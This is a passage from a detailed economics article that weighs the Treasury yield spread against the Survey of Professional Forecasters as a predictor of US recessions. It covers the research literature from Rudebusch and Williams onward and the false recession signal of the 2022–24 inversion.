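| 4 | 0.342 / 0.400 | 0.311† / 0.321† | 0.259 / 0.272 | 0.220 / 0.192 |

Over the full period, the forecasters had clearly smaller errors than the spread for the current quarter, although the difference was not significant at the 5 percent level. One quarter ahead, their errors were about the same. Beyond that, the spread had smaller errors, and the difference was significant at three and four quarters. Results with the advance data were similar. Four quarters ahead, the spread's root mean squared error was 0.317 and the SPF's was 0.351.

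The pattern fits the information each forecast uses. Forecasters follow data on employment, sales and production, which reveal a good deal about the current quarter. The spread mainly reflects monetary policy, which affects output after several quarters. Once a recession begins, the Federal Reserve usually cuts short-term rates and the spread widens, so a model based on the spread can predict expansion while output is still falling.

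Because the panelists may have cared more about missing a recession than about raising a false alarm, Rudebusch and Williams also compared the forecasts with a weight of 0.8 on errors in quarters when GDP fell and 0.2 on errors in other quarters. The SPF forecasts were still never significantly more accurate than the spread's at the 5 percent level. Four quarters ahead, the spread's forecasts were still significantly more accurate, at the 5 percent level for absolute errors and the 10 percent level for squared errors.

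The panelists' stated probabilities of a decline in GDP seem to have been serious forecasts, not careless answers given with less thought than their forecasts of GDP itself. Rudebusch and Williams converted the median GDP forecast into an implied probability of decline, assuming that forecast errors follow a bell curve as wide as the past errors at that horizon. The implied probabilities tracked the reported ones fairly closely and were slightly less accurate, with a log score of 0.411 four quarters ahead against 0.400 for the reported ones.

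The results from 1988 onwards matter most for the charge that forecasters ignored a known indicator, but they are weaker than they look. The spread still had better scores than the SPF at three and four quarters ahead. At four quarters, though, only the difference in mean absolute error was significant with the first-final data, and that measure favours forecasts that always put the chance of recession near zero. A forecast of zero every quarter would have had a mean absolute error of 0.052, against 0.147 for the spread and 0.205 for the SPF. The log score at three quarters is better evidence, because its penalty for always forecasting zero would have been infinite. Croushore and Marsten (2014), in *The Continuing Power of the Yield Spread in Forecasting Recessions*, later replicated the main findings.

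### Whether the forecasters added anything

A forecast can be worse than its rival on average and still contain something the rival lacks. Rudebusch and Williams tested for this by mixing the two, again for the years from 1988:

mixed forecast = λ × SPF + (1 − λ) × spread model

They then looked for the weight λ on the SPF forecast that made the combined forecast most accurate. For the current quarter it was close to one, so the spread added almost nothing to the SPF forecast. Four quarters ahead, the best weight was zero on all three measures, so giving the SPF any weight made the combined forecast worse.

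A weight of zero could mean that the panel knew nothing about the coming year, or that it knew something but stated its probabilities too high. The mixture has no constant term to correct a forecaster who is always too high. For example, suppose a panel gives a probability of 30 percent before every decline in GDP and 20 percent at all other times. Its forecasts would separate the two cases perfectly, but a mixture of this form might still give them little weight because 20 percent is far too high for an ordinary quarter.

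The panel's growth forecasts offer a test that does allow for a constant bias. Rudebusch and Williams took the error in each forecast of real GDP growth and fitted

forecast error = a + b × SPF growth forecast + c × spread in the previous quarter

If the panelists had used all the information available at the time, none of it should help to predict their errors, and a, b and c should all be zero. Without the spread in the equation, the forecasts passed this test. The average error was not significantly different from zero, and the errors were unrelated to the forecasts. With the spread included, the forecasts failed at every horizon from one quarter to four. The coefficient on the spread was 0.88 in absolute value at two quarters and 0.68 at four, so a spread one percentage point lower was associated with annualized growth about 0.7 points weaker than the panel had forecast a year earlier.

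Rudebusch and Williams must have entered the spread in this regression as the short rate minus the long rate, because the other numbers in the same table are consistent only if the spread averaged about −1.6. The minus sign on the published coefficients therefore agrees with their argument that forecasters were too optimistic when the curve was flat. If the spread were the long rate minus the short rate, the minus sign would imply the opposite.

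This evidence is also weaker from 1988 on. The coefficient on the spread four quarters ahead falls to 0.43 and is not significant by itself, although the joint test of all three coefficients still narrowly rejects the forecasts, with a p-value of 0.05. The regressions also use data from the whole period, so a forecaster in 1975 could not have known how large a correction to make. They are good evidence that the panel underused the spread in the 1970s and early 1980s, but only suggestive evidence that it continued to do so.

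### Both forecasts against a constant

Beating the SPF matters only if the SPF itself forecast well. Rudebusch and Williams did not score the simplest alternative, a forecaster who gives the same probability every quarter, but its score can be calculated from the GDP outcomes in their appendix. GDP fell in 19 of the 154 quarters from late 1968 to early 2007, or 12.3 percent. From 1988 it fell in four of 77, or 5.2 percent. In the table, the figures for the spread and the SPF come from Rudebusch and Williams, and the three rows for constant or running frequencies are calculated from their appendix.

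| Four quarters ahead | 1968–2007: RMSE / log score | 1988–2007: RMSE / log score |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | 0.311 / 0.321 | 0.220 / 0.192 |
| Constant equal to the period's own frequency | 0.329 / 0.374 | 0.222 / 0.204 |
| Running frequency since 1968 | | 0.248 / 0.261 |
| SPF | 0.342 / 0.400 | 0.259 / 0.272 |
| Constant 19.5%, the frequency before 1988 | | 0.264 / 0.290 |

Over the full period, the spread beat a constant forecast by a useful margin, while the SPF did worse than the constant. The SPF's log score was 0.079 worse than the spread's. About two thirds of that gap was the spread's advantage over the constant, and the rest was the SPF's shortfall against it.

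After 1988, the gap between the SPF and the spread is almost the same, at 0.080 in log score, but about 85 percent of it now comes from the forecasters doing worse than the constant. The spread beats the constant by only 0.012 in log score and 0.002 in root mean squared error. The sample has only four quarters of falling GDP, three of them in a row, so neither margin can establish that the spread is the better predictor.

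Even this small lead depends on which GDP figures count. The government first reported that GDP grew at an annual rate of 0.4 percent in the second quarter of 1991, then changed this to a fall of 0.5 percent. On the advance figures, therefore, only three quarters after 1988 were negative, and a constant set at that frequency scores 0.194 and 0.165. The spread's scores on the same figures were 0.203 and 0.176, slightly worse than the constant's. (This calculation assumes that the appendix has the labels on its advance and latest-revised columns the wrong way round. As labelled, the advance data would contain five declines after 1988, and the errors reported in the paper would have gone up with the advance data instead of down.)

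The constant has an unfair advantage because it uses hindsight. Nobody in 1988 knew that GDP would fall in only four of the next 77 quarters. It had fallen in 15 of the previous 77, or 19.5 percent, and a forecaster who kept forecasting a 19.5 percent chance of decline would have done a little worse than the SPF. One who updated the frequency each quarter would have done a little better than the SPF but much worse than the spread. So after 1988 the spread did beat the benchmarks that a forecaster could have calculated at the time.

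The spread model outperformed the SPF mostly because it overstated the risk of recession by less on average. Rudebusch and Williams reported that SPF probabilities were between four and six percentage points too high on average over the full period, while the spread model's were at most three points too high. Both overstated the risk by more after 1988, when recessions became rarer. Rudebusch and Williams counted the panel's "sustained 20% or so chance of a recession" during the long expansions among the clear failings of its year-ahead forecasts. They acknowledged that the spread model's smaller average error explained much of its success in the later period, but it also did better in the quarters when GDP fell.

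The SPF's panel of about thirty professional economists revised their forecasts every quarter, but their year-ahead forecasts were no more accurate than a constant one. A forecaster who had said 17 percent every quarter from 1988 to early 2007 would have had a mean absolute error of 0.204, compared with the SPF's 0.205. The root mean squared error would have been 0.251 and the log score 0.269, both slightly better than the SPF's 0.259 and 0.272.

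### Why the forecasters make a weak benchmark a year ahead

Other researchers had found the same weakness without using the yield curve. Braun and Yaniv's *A case study of expert judgment* (1992) compared economists' probabilities of a downturn with models based only on how often downturns had occurred. The economists were more accurate at short horizons and the models at long ones.

Lahiri and Wang (2006), in *Evaluating Probability Forecasts*, examined the SPF from 1968 to the middle of 2004 and measured its skill as

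skill = 1 − Brier score of the SPF / Brier score of a constant 14 percent

where 14 percent was roughly the share of quarters in which GDP fell, according to the revised figures published each July. A skill of zero means that the panel did no better than the constant. They also compared the panel's average probability for quarters in which GDP fell with its average for all the others. The last column of the table shows how often a user would have had a false alarm, as a share of quarters without a decline, after setting the alarm low enough to catch 90 percent of the declines.

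| Quarters ahead | Skill | Average probability when GDP fell | Average probability otherwise | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 56% | 14% | 16% |
| 1 | 0.19 | 38% | 16% | 19% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 26% | 17% | 64% |
| 3 | −0.002 | 19% | 17% | 81% |
| 4 | −0.05 | 18% | 18% | 91% |

Four quarters ahead, the panel gave a decline in GDP an average probability of 18 percent, whether or not GDP went on to fall. The mixing test had left open whether the panel knew something about the timing of recessions but stated its probabilities too high. If so, its average probability would have been higher for quarters when GDP fell than for other quarters, and at this horizon it was not. To catch nine declines out of ten, a user would have had to treat any forecast above 10 percent as a warning, which would have meant being on alert almost all the time.

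On the same measure, the spread's skill four quarters ahead was 0.11 over the full period and about 0.02 from 1988, calculated from the forecast errors Rudebusch and Williams report and the outcomes in their appendix. The full-period figure is modest but well above the −0.08 calculated for the SPF. The figure from 1988 is close to zero, though the constant forecast used for comparison was set with knowledge that the period was unusually calm.

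Standard calibration tests can miss the panel's weakness. A forecaster is well calibrated if events to which they give a 20 percent chance happen about 20 percent of the time. In Lahiri and Wang's tests, the SPF forecasts passed at every horizon and were best calibrated four quarters ahead, where they were least useful. Anyone who always forecasts a probability near the long-run average will be roughly calibrated, because the event happens at about that rate over time. The paper's published version, *Evaluating probability forecasts for GDP declines using alternative methodologies* (2013), found weaker calibration, but it too found skill only up to two quarters ahead.

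Lahiri and Wang suspected that forecasting GDP declines beyond two quarters might not be possible with the knowledge economists had. Their evidence can't establish this, because it covers only the forecasts the panel made, not those it could have made. Rudebusch and Williams had instead concluded, in the abstract of their 2007 draft, that professional forecasters had "essentially no ability" to predict recessions a few quarters ahead even though the yield curve contained useful information. The full-period scores support their view, since the spread beat a constant set with hindsight. Most of that support comes from before 1988, when 15 of the 19 declines occurred.

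The panel still forecasts in much the same way. In the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2026 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2026), the average probability of a GDP decline was 13.3 percent for the current quarter, down from 25.1 percent in the previous survey. It was 20.8 percent for the third quarter of 2027, for which the median growth forecast was 2.2 percent.

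## Whether the spread still beats professional forecasters

Rudebusch and Williams's test ended in early 2007. Other economists have since repeated it with newer data, first adding the 2007–09 recession and then the years up to 2023. The spread still did well at long horizons, but the latest test ends just before the year-ahead forecasts that went wrong because of the 2023 inversion.

### Adding the recession of 2007–09

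Croushore and Marsten (2016), in *Reassessing the Relative Power of the Yield Spread in Forecasting Recessions*, reproduced the original results. They then extended the sample through the 2007–09 recession, changed its starting date, scored the forecasts against other versions of the GDP figures and tried rolling windows. A rolling window drops the oldest quarter whenever it adds a new one, so the model's estimates can adjust if the link between the spread and GDP has changed. An expanding sample keeps every past quarter, so after fifty years a new quarter hardly moves the estimates.

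The spread beat the SPF in all these versions, and Croushore and Marsten called the finding "robust in all dimensions". This largely rules out the possibility that Rudebusch and Williams's result depended on a lucky starting date or a convenient set of GDP figures. It does less to address the shortage of recessions, since the longer sample adds only one. Rolling windows can make the shortage worse. A window covering 1988 to early 2007 would have just four declines from which to estimate the model.

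*The Yield Spread Puzzle and the Information Content of SPF Forecasts* (Lahiri, Monokroussos and Zhao, 2012) compared the two sets of forecasts from early 1982 to the third quarter of 2011. It kept the R1 definition and the one-variable probit but added two scores meant for rare events. The Kuiper score is the share of declines that a forecaster warned about, minus the share of other quarters for which the forecaster gave a false warning. The odds ratio is the odds of a warning before a decline divided by the odds of a warning at other times. Worthless forecasts have a Kuiper score of 0 and an odds ratio of 1.

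| Quarters ahead | SPF: odds ratio / Kuiper / Brier | Spread: odds ratio / Kuiper / Brier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.13 / 0.54 / 0.04 | 1.60 / 0.05 / 0.08 |
| 1 | 6.07 / 0.37 / 0.05 | 2.28 / 0.10 / 0.08 |
| 2 | 2.62 / 0.17 / 0.07 | 2.27 / 0.11 / 0.07 |
| 3 | 1.31 / 0.04 / 0.08 | 2.78 / 0.14 / 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.95 / −0.01 / 0.09 | 2.16 / 0.11 / 0.07 |

The forecasters were far better for the current quarter and the next one. By four quarters their forecasts had no value as warnings, and the spread's Brier scores were significantly better at both three and four quarters. Still, a Kuiper score of 0.11 is poor on a scale where 1 is perfect. (The paper doesn't state what probability counted as a warning, so the Brier scores are the safer comparison.)

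### Whether forecasters were using better information

Professional forecasters might have had a good reason to ignore the spread if they followed other data that served them better. Lahiri and colleagues checked this with nearly 200 economic series, which they condensed into two "dynamic factors". Each factor is an estimated common movement running through many of the series. They then fitted

P(GDP falls) = Φ(a + b × SPF + c × spread + d₁ × factor 1 + d₂ × factor 2)

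At the 10 percent level, the SPF forecasts were significant from the current quarter to three quarters ahead, and the spread was significant from two to four quarters ahead. The factors helped only with the current quarter. Four quarters ahead, the spread had a coefficient of −0.765 and a p-value of 0.016, while the SPF's p-value was 0.795. So the forecasters had not passed over the spread for a better predictor, at least not one that two factors could capture. But these are in-sample estimates from 119 quarters with few declines, and they could easily have missed a useful but minor predictor.

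Lahiri and colleagues also examined what explained the SPF forecasts. The factors and the spread's recent values accounted for 71 percent of the variation in the panel's average forecast for the current quarter. That share fell to 43 percent at two quarters, 11 percent at three and 2 percent at four, so the year-ahead average barely responded to the state of the economy.

For the ten most accurate forecasters, by contrast, the same variables explained 38 percent of the variation in their average forecast four quarters ahead, and the spread alone explained 10 percent. Lahiri and colleagues saw this as a first step towards solving the puzzle, because it suggested that the best forecasters did use the yield curve.

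The ten forecasters were picked afresh each quarter by squared forecast error, apparently after it was known whether GDP had fallen. If thirty forecasters chose probabilities at random, spread evenly between 0 and 40 percent, the ten closest to the outcome would average about 33 percent when GDP fell and 7 percent when it didn't. Their average would then be correlated with anything that predicts GDP, including the spread, even though none of them had used it. A fairer test would choose the ten on their past record and follow their later forecasts.

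The estimates also support this explanation less than the paper's summary suggests. Once the factors are in the equation, the spread has no significant relation to the top ten's forecasts at two, three or four quarters ahead, with p-values of 0.45, 0.74 and 0.59. Forecasters surely differ in how closely they watch the curve, but this is weak evidence that the better forecasters watch it more closely.

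### The test up to 2023

*Reassessing the Predictive Power of the Yield Spread for Recessions* (Coe and Vahey, 2025) extended the comparison to the end of 2023, in light of recent movements in the yield curve. Coe and Vahey reconstructed the information available at each date. The GDP data available in February 1996 had no figure for the previous quarter, so for the tests on advance data they assumed that output had not changed (Coe and Vahey, 2024, *Data and Code Archive for Reassessing the Predictive Power*). They also tried a logit instead of the probit, a simple indicator of inversion instead of the spread, and fluctuation tests, which compare two forecasts within a moving window to see whether one has lost its advantage.

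Coe and Vahey concluded that the spread still performed "relatively well" at the longer horizons of the survey. This result does little to defend the spread after its failure in 2023, because the sample excludes the high recession probabilities for 2024 that the deep inversion of 2023 produced. The last target is the fourth quarter of 2023, and the model's inputs lag the survey by a quarter. The last spread tested at four quarters ahead is therefore the average for July to September 2022, before the curve inverted. At three quarters ahead, it is the average for October to December 2022, when the curve had only just inverted.

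Another difficulty in the longer sample is that the first two quarters of 2022 count as R1 recession quarters, because the government first reported that GDP fell in both. The NBER never declared a recession, and the spread had been positive a year earlier.

Coe and Vahey also tested a second predictor, the Chicago Fed's National Financial Conditions Index, which measures how tight or loose conditions are in US financial markets. The bank revises past values when it updates the index, so Coe and Vahey used the version current at each date. The index also did relatively well at the longer horizons, which is further evidence that the SPF's year-ahead forecasts are easy to match.

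### What forecasters expected for 2023 and 2024

The panel became much more pessimistic during 2022. In the Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2022 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2022), it put the chance of falling GDP at roughly one in three for each of the next few quarters. The *Fourth Quarter 2022 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2022) raised the estimates for the four quarters of 2023 to 47.2, 49.4, 46.1 and 43.5 percent, but GDP rose in all four.

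Forecasters outside the SPF panel were similarly pessimistic. The St. Louis Fed's *Professional Forecasters Outlook for 2023 and Caveats Based on Past Performance* (2023) reported that the average growth forecast for 2023 in the Blue Chip survey, a separate poll of economists, was 0.3 percent. Even the ten most optimistic forecasts averaged only 1.3 percent. By November 2023 the SPF panel expected growth of 2.4 percent for the year, so the Blue Chip average was about two points too low, twice its usual error.

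The table compares the SPF's year-ahead forecasts with the spread. The third column gives the spread at which the New York Fed's formula would produce the panel's probability. The last column describes the quarterly average spread that Rudebusch and Williams's model would have used for the same forecast.

| Quarter forecast | SPF, four quarters ahead | Equivalent spread | Spread available to the model |
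|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2023 | 25.5% | 0.20 | Q1 2022, well above zero |
| Q3 2023 | 34.1% | −0.20 | Q2 2022, well above zero |
| Q4 2023 | 43.5% | −0.58 | Q3 2022, above zero |
| Q1 2024 | 31.8% | −0.09 | Q4 2022, slightly below zero |
| Q2 2024 | 31.8% | −0.09 | Q1 2023, far below zero |
| Q3 2024 | 34.4% | −0.21 | Q2 2023, far below zero |
| Q4 2024 | 34.7% | −0.22 | Q3 2023, far below zero |

The forecasters made the bigger mistake for 2023. The panel gave a probability of 43.5 percent for the last quarter, while the New York Fed's formula gives less than 30 percent when the spread is positive. The panel's forecast has a Brier penalty of 0.19, compared with less than 0.09 for the formula.

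For most of 2024 the professional forecasters did better than the spread. In the spring of 2023 the monthly spread fell to about −1.70 percentage points, at which the formula gives a 71 percent chance of recession. The Philadelphia Fed's *Third Quarter 2023 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2023) put the chance of a fall in GDP in the third quarter of 2024 at 34.4 percent. GDP rose in that quarter and throughout the year, so the squared errors are about 0.50 for the formula's highest reading and 0.12 for the panel. The comparison is rough because the formula predicts NBER recession months, not quarters of falling GDP. A model fitted to those quarters would give somewhat different probabilities, but they would still have risen just as the panel's were levelling off.

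Both missed, but in different ways, and there is little sign that the panel had learned to follow the spread. The panel's year-ahead probability climbed from 25.5 to 43.5 percent over three surveys while the spread used in the model was still positive. It then dropped to 31.8 percent in the Philadelphia Fed's *First Quarter 2023 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2023) and stayed there in its *Second Quarter 2023 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2023), although the inversion was getting much deeper. Some panelists may have been watching the two-year version of the spread, which tends to invert earlier, or may have expected the three-month version to follow. It seems more likely that most were reacting to high inflation and the Federal Reserve's rapid rate increases, which were also flattening the curve.

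The November 2022 survey suggests that the panel feared a recession but had little idea when it would come. For early 2023, the median growth forecast was 0.2 percent, which fits a probability of decline near one half. For the fourth quarter of that year, the median forecast was 2.1 percent, yet the average probability of decline was still 43.5 percent. If growth forecasts have bell-shaped errors, those two figures imply a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points, which is implausibly large. Averages and medians can diverge when a panel disagrees, and some members perhaps expected a late recession while others expected one to be over by then, but either way the probability was a poor guide to that quarter.

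The panel also kept moving its warning to later quarters. It cut its probability for the third quarter of 2023 from 45.2 to 21.7 percent once that quarter had begun. Three months later, in the Philadelphia Fed's *Fourth Quarter 2023 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2023), it raised its probability for the first quarter of 2024 to 40.9 percent. It then cut that figure to 17.3 percent in the *First Quarter 2024 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2024).

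### A challenge in the current quarter

The SPF's strength has always been the quarter in progress, where the spread is little use. Furno and Giannone (2024), in *Nowcasting Recession Risk*, challenged it there. A nowcast estimates the present state of the economy before the official figures arrive. Theirs is a logistic regression, or logit:

P(recession this month) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × PMI + c × CISS))

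The PMI is a monthly survey of manufacturers' purchasing managers, and the CISS is a European Central Bank index of stress in bond, share, money and currency markets and among financial intermediaries. Both are available by the first business day of the following month. Furno and Giannone fitted the model to NBER recession dates from 1980 to 2021. They left out the latest two years of recession dates for their out-of-sample estimates because the NBER takes a long time to announce them.

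The nowcast was about as good as the SPF at identifying downturns and better at recognising expansions. This fits the SPF's record in 2023, when its current-quarter probabilities of a decline were 40.4, 38.8, 21.7 and 31.8 percent, but no quarter declined. However, the model's sample ends before 2023. The European Central Bank's index also dates only from 2012, with earlier values filled in afterwards, so its designers knew about the 2008 financial crisis when they built it.

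### Why forecasters neglected the spread

Forecasters may have underrated the delayed effects of monetary policy, which would explain why their growth forecasts were too optimistic when the curve was flat, especially before the mid-1980s. *Can Yield Curve Inversions Be Predicted?*, a 2018 Cleveland Fed commentary, adds that forecasters failed to foresee the inversions before the recessions of 1990–91, 2001 and 2008–09. Each time they underestimated how far short-term rates would rise, and expecting less tightening would tend to raise their growth forecasts. Before the 2008–09 recession, they also overestimated long-term rates.

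However, the forecasters' failure to foresee an inversion cannot fully explain their mistake. The model used only past spreads, which every panelist could look up, so the forecasters must have given too little weight to an inversion that had already happened.

The forecasters may have seen the inversion and discounted it. There is usually a plausible argument that this time is different. In 2006, the argument was that an unusually small term premium had inverted the curve, so the inversion was weak evidence about expected growth. A recession followed, but those who dismissed the signal in 2023 were right. Discounting the curve is a mistake only if the reasons for doing so are wrong more often than the curve is, and there have been too few inversions to measure that well. This also doesn't explain why the panel kept giving a 20 percent chance of decline during long expansions, when the curve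 was not inverted.

Concern for reputation might explain that better. An economist who predicts a recession alone and gets it wrong looks foolish, while a mistake shared with everyone else does little harm, so a cautious forecaster stays near the customary figure. Such caution would produce year-ahead probabilities that hardly vary. But the SPF releases individual answers under code numbers, which removes most of the public embarrassment, and the panel readily abandoned its customary figure in 2022. A forecaster who has no idea what will happen in a year would also give much the same answer every quarter. The survey's averages can't distinguish caution from ignorance, and although following the same panelists through several inversions might, few stay on the panel long enough to see more than one or two.

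## The case that the spread has lost predictive power

Professional forecasters are poor at predicting recessions a year ahead, so the spread could keep outperforming them even after losing much of its accuracy. Economists reported such a loss in the 1990s, more than two decades before the false alarm of 2022.

### Weaker growth forecasts after the mid-1980s

The early doubts were about the spread's ability to predict growth. Dotsey (1998), in *The Predictive Content of the Interest Rate Term Spread for Future Economic Growth*, found that the spread still helped to predict both growth and recessions, but also saw "a noticeable deterioration in recent years". Wheelock and Wohar (2009) gave the details in their survey of this research, *Can the Term Spread Predict Output Growth and Recessions?* In Dotsey's data, which began in 1955, the spread forecast growth less accurately from 1985 to 1997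 than before, and in those later years it added nothing to a model that already included past growth and short-term interest rates. Stock and Watson (2003) found that between 1985 and 1999 the spread predicted growth less accurately than growth's own past values did.

Estrella, Rodrigues and Schich (2000), in *How Stable Is the Predictive Power of the Yield Curve?*, tried to date the change. They used the gap between a longer-term yield and the one-year yield to predict the growth of industrial production over the next one to three years. For each possible break date, they checked whether a single equation fitted the months on both sides. Testing hundreds of dates will turn up one that looks like a break, so they compared their largest result with the largest that chance alone would tend to produce. They found a break in the American data around September 1983, but only for forecasts one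 year ahead and only at the 10 percent significance level, and they found none in the German data. They linked the American date to Paul Volcker's Federal Reserve, which by 1983 had essentially completed its move to a policy more focused on inflation.

Giacomini and Rossi (2006), in *How Stable is the Forecasting Performance of the Yield Curve for Output Growth?*, looked for "forecast breakdowns", periods when an equation's forecast errors are larger than its past fit would suggest. Wheelock and Wohar report that the paper found breakdowns in 1974–76 and 1979–87, when Arthur Burns, William Miller and Volcker chaired the Federal Reserve. The yield curve became more reliable in the early years of Alan Greenspan's chairmanship, which began in 1987. This is hard to reconcile with Dotsey's results, in which the bad years start in 1985. Luca Benati and Charles Goodhart, also in the survey, found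 that the spread had significant predictive power for growth in only one postwar period, 1979–87, the same years in which Giacomini and Rossi found a breakdown.

Both findings can be right. If a strong relationship has recently changed, a forecaster who still uses the old coefficients will make large errors. Michael Bordo and Joseph Haubrich divided the years from 1875 to 1997 into nine periods and found that the spread improved growth forecasts in only three. These studies are better evidence that the relationship keeps changing than that it has steadily weakened.

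### Why recession forecasts held up better

Recession forecasts did not seem to have this problem. Estrella and colleagues ran the same tests on probit models and found no instability at any horizon in either country. Wheelock and Wohar concluded from the wider literature that the spread predicts recessions more reliably than it predicts growth.

A growth forecast has to get the size of every rise and fall right, including the difference between a good year and a very good one. A recession forecast only has to separate the bad periods from the rest. Suppose that growth averages −1 percent in quarters that come a year after an inversion and 3 percent in all others, with a standard deviation of 2 points in both groups. The share of the variation in growth that inversions explain is then

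R² = p(1 − p)d² / (p(1 − p)d² + s²)

where p is the share of quarters that come a year after an inversion, d is the 4-point difference in average growth and s is the standard deviation. If p is one in five, R² is 0.39. If p is one in 20, R² is only 0.16, although an inversion is just as good a warning as before. The US economy went through a change of about this size. In Rudebusch and Williams's data, GDP fell in roughly one quarter in five before 1988 and one in 20 from then until early 2007.

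Other research in the survey fits this explanation. John Galbraith and Greg Tkacz found that in the United States and Canada, changes in the spread affect expected growth less once the spread is above a certain level. A long expansion with a steep yield curve would therefore weaken the measured link with growth, even if inversions still preceded recessions. Antonello D'Agostino, Domenico Giannone and Paolo Surico found that forecasts based on other indicators, and those made by professionals, also lost accuracy after 1984 relative to a very simple benchmark, so the cause was probably not specific to the yield curve.

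But a shortage of recessions also makes it hard to show that recession forecasts held up. Estrella and colleagues used data that end in 1998 and include only one recession after September 1983, the 1990–91 recession, for which the spread's signal was weak. They could have learned little from any test of whether recession forecasts had deteriorated along with growth forecasts.

Chauvet and Potter (2005), in *Forecasting recessions using the yield curve*, found instability in recession forecasts when they compared four probit models using US data from 1954 to 2001. The simplest model has the same coefficients throughout and treats each month's outcome as independent once the spread is known. The most elaborate can change from one business cycle to the next, and its errors can persist from month to month. The evidence strongly favoured the most elaborate model.

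If the link between the spread and recessions changes with each cycle, that is a problem for anyone using the New York Fed's formula, which applies one pair of constants to every cycle. Forecasters would also struggle to adjust for the change, because nobody can estimate the current cycle's link until the cycle has produced a recession.

### The record in other countries

If an inverted curve signals a coming recession in the United States, it should do so in similar economies too. Chinn and Kucko (2015), in *The Predictive Power of the Yield Curve Across Countries and Time*, tested this with data from nine countries for 1970–2013. They used the ten-year yield minus the three-month yield, or the nearest equivalent, to predict industrial production growth over the next twelve months. Over the whole period, a wider spread went with faster growth in all nine countries. The fit was less consistent,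 especially when they split the data at the end of 1997.

The last column of the table covers a different model, a probit for whether any of the next twelve months will be in recession. Chinn and Kucko did not fit this model for the Netherlands.

| Country | Growth, R², 1970–97 | Growth, R², 1998–2013 | Recession, pseudo-R², 1970–2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| Canada | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
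| United Kingdom | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Japan | 0.21 | 0.04 | under 0.01 |
| France | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Germany | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Italy | 0.18 | 0.19 | under 0.01 |
| Netherlands | 0.12 | 0.13 | |
| Sweden | 0.04 | 0.45 | 0.11 |

The fit got much worse in the United States, Canada and Japan, and much better in Germany and Sweden. Japan's short-term rates were close to zero for most of the later period, so the central bank could hardly cut them further and the spread could not vary in the usual way. Chinn and Kucko expected something similar in the United States, where the Federal Reserve had also cut its rate to nearly zero.

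The relationship between the spread and American growth weakened less than the drop in R² suggests. An extra percentage point on the spread went with 1.37 points of extra growth over the following year in the earlier period and 1.19 points in the later one, so most of the loss of fit came from other influences on output. For growth over two years, the American R² was 0.33 in the earlier period and 0.34 in the later one.

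The recession models support the sceptical case more strongly. In the American model, the probability of a recession within the next year is 16 percent when the spread is 1.0 and 66 percent when it is −1.0. In the British model, the same change raises the probability only from 27 to 34 percent. Wheelock and Wohar noted that no recession followed the British inversions of 1985 and 1997–98. The models for Britain, Canada, France and Sweden worked reasonably well up to 1990 but gave no useful warning of the recession that began in the United States in 2007 and then reached other countries. Chinn and Kucko saw some evidence that the United States is "something of an outlier". If so, the spread's record there may be partly luck, although it may also reflect differences in how central banks set interest rates.

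They also ran a test with the first published GDP figures, which are closer to what a forecaster would have had at the time. From 1987 to 2013, the spread explained 7 percent of the variation in GDP growth over the next four quarters in the United States and 26 percent in Canada. With revised data the American figure was 5 percent, so revisions do not explain the poor American result.

When Chinn and Kucko re-estimated the growth equation over successive ten-year windows, however, they found that the link between the spread and growth weakened in most countries during the calm years before 2007, then strengthened in many of them around the 2007–09 recession. The yield curve had inverted in 2006, but they recalled general agreement before the recession that more credible monetary policy had made the curve no longer useful as an early warning.

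### The inversion that began in 2022

The Federal Reserve raised short-term rates rapidly in 2022 to bring down inflation after the pandemic. The ten-year minus two-year spread turned negative in July, and the ten-year minus three-month spread did so in November. BMO's *The Yield Curve… Again* (2024), a note from the Canadian bank's economists, attributed the delay to the three-month yield, which stays closer to the current policy rate. The two-year yield had already risen because investors expected further rate increases.

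The inversion lasted more than two years, and the spread fell to a low of about −1.70 in the spring of 2023. That was roughly eight times as far below zero as the −0.21 that preceded the 1990 recession. Of the past inversions listed earlier, only the one in early 1981 was deeper, at −2.18. The table shows the results of applying the New York Fed's formula to the recent inversion.

| Date | Spread | Probability of recession twelve months later | Outcome |
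|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | below zero | over 30% | no recession |
| Spring 2023 | about −1.70 | 71% | no recession |
| August 2024 | −1.32 | 62% | no recession |
| Late September 2024 (not a monthly average) | −0.82 | 49% | no recession |
| September 2026 | 0.90 | 13% | not yet known |

A recession forecast can be proved wrong only if it has a deadline, so BMO set one based on how long past inversions had lasted before a recession began. For the three-month version of the spread, the seven recessions from 1969 to 2007 started six to 17 months after the curve inverted, with an average of 12 months. On that record, a recession should have begun around November 2023, and no later than April 2024.

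GDP rose in every quarter of 2023 and 2024, and in the second quarter of 2024 it was 3.0 percent higher than a year earlier. BMO found that four of the six monthly indicators the NBER committee follows most closely were still at their peaks in September 2024: payroll employment, income excluding government transfers, consumer spending and business sales. The other two had fallen only slightly. Employment in the household survey was 0.3 percent below its November 2023 level, and industrial production was 0.4 percent below its September 2022 level.

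This was a clearer failure than the one in 1966, which defenders could partly excuse because the economy did weaken. That argument is hard to make when the economy grew 3 percent.

Some analysts treat the end of an inversion as the real warning, because a central bank often cuts short-term rates just as a recession approaches. BMO also tested this idea and found that the three-month version of the spread had turned positive again before only three of the nine recessions from 1957 to 2007, by two to seven months. In most of the others, the curve was still inverted when the recession began. However, those three recessions were the most recent of the nine, so the idea had supporters in 2024.

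The prediction that a recession would begin within seven months of the curve turning positive also failed. According to Phillips, the curve stayed inverted until 2025. Even if it turned positive as late as December of that year, the seven months ended in July 2026, and no recession had appeared by August. That result is provisional for the most recent months because the NBER has sometimes taken a year to announce a peak, but the NBER would very probably have announced a 2024 peak by now.

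BMO concluded that the yield curve might have become less dependable. It argued that lower long-run interest rates, steadier inflation expectations and the Federal Reserve's bond purchases had all flattened the curve, so it now inverted too easily.

### Doubts while the curve was still inverted

In a Reuters poll of 6–12 March 2024, which Econbrowser reported that month, 22 of 34 bond strategists said that the yield curve's predictive power was not what it once was. One argument was that the curve could stay inverted without a recession because pension funds were buying enough long-term bonds to hold long yields down, while a strong economy allowed the Federal Reserve to keep short rates high.

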